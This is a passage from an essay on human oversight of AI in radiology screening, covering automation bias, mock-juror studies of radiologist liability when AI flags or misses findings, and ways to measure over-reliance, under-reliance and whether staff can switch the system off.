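Whether the blame is fair depends on what that person could have done. According to Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. The Washington controller had the power to separate the helicopter and the jet, but he had little chance to use it because his workload was heavy and the alert came late.

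Accident investigators sometimes look beyond the person closest to the accident. The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for the Guam crash, but its final report on the Washington collision stressed systemic failures. Sometimes, though, the person did have a fair chance to prevent the harm, and excusing everyone would remove a reason to check the software. Thomas Dratsch, who led the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that people rely on software less blindly when they feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability can have this effect only when people have the time and information to decide for themselves.

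### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Juries may be harsher than accident investigators. Michael Bernstein's group at Brown University tested this with 1,334 American adults, who read about a radiologist facing a lawsuit for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from a company that sells radiology AI, gives the share who would have held the radiologist liable:

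| What the radiologist missed | AI had flagged it | AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something AI found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it when no AI was used.

If real juries think the same way, legal liability encourages the habits that Article 14 is meant to discourage. Radiologists take a legal risk when they dismiss a flag, so it is safer for them to follow up even flags that look wrong. They are in a better legal position if the AI also missed what they missed, which gives them less legal reason to stay alert when no flag appears. Hospital managers may also be reluctant to keep records of overruled flags, because lawyers could use those records.

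Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false reduced the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed the AI had flagged, from 72.9% to 48.8%. Most flags in breast screening are false, so a defence lawyer there might have an even more persuasive figure.

The radiologist's routine also affects how jurors see the case. In a second experiment, 282 participants considered a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. Fewer participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had done a double read with AI rather than a single read, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). An extra reading may sway jurors more than it helps patients, since the Milan radiologists were almost as likely to adopt a wrong rating when they had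 first done their own reading.

These participants read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with one another, so the percentages predict verdicts poorly. The difference between the cases that AI flagged and those it missed is more informative.

### Measuring whether oversight works

Oversight can fail because people accept wrong advice or because they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these over-reliance and under-reliance. To count them, an organisation needs to know what the person would have decided alone, so it has to record an answer before the AI's appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four outcomes:

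| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

When a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. This is one reason a high agreement rate is weak evidence of good oversight. Stellar Cyber's security agent had a 99.7% agreement rate. If it was wrong in 1% of cases, people corrected at most three in ten of its errors.

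An organisation also has to learn which answers were right. Suppose a service screens 50,000 women a year, 450 of whom have cancer, and its AI misses 45 of those cancers. Even if the service eventually identified all 45, its estimate of the share of them that its readers catch would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Many would be found only as interval cancers, up to three years later in Britain, whereas planted cases give an answer sooner.

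If people record their answers before seeing the AI's output, the same cases can show how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together. In a made-up example, readers see 100 planted cancers. Their first answers find 75, the AI finds 85, and their final answers, given after seeing the AI's output, find 88. The final result is better than that of the readers or the AI alone, but readers may still have dropped correct answers. If their first answers included nine of the 15 cancers that the AI missed, and their final answers include only five of those, they gave up four cancers they had already found. A change in the routine might keep some of those findings. The service would need the same figures for healthy women, because readers can always find more cancers by recalling more people.

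Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so counting errors is only a first step. A missed aggressive cancer matters more than several unnecessary recalls, and a screening service has to decide how much more before it can say whether its oversight is worthwhile. It also has to test whether its overseers can stop the system in practice. A hospital could switch off its AI on an ordinary working day, time how long staff take to return to reading scans without it, and count the cases still waiting that evening.
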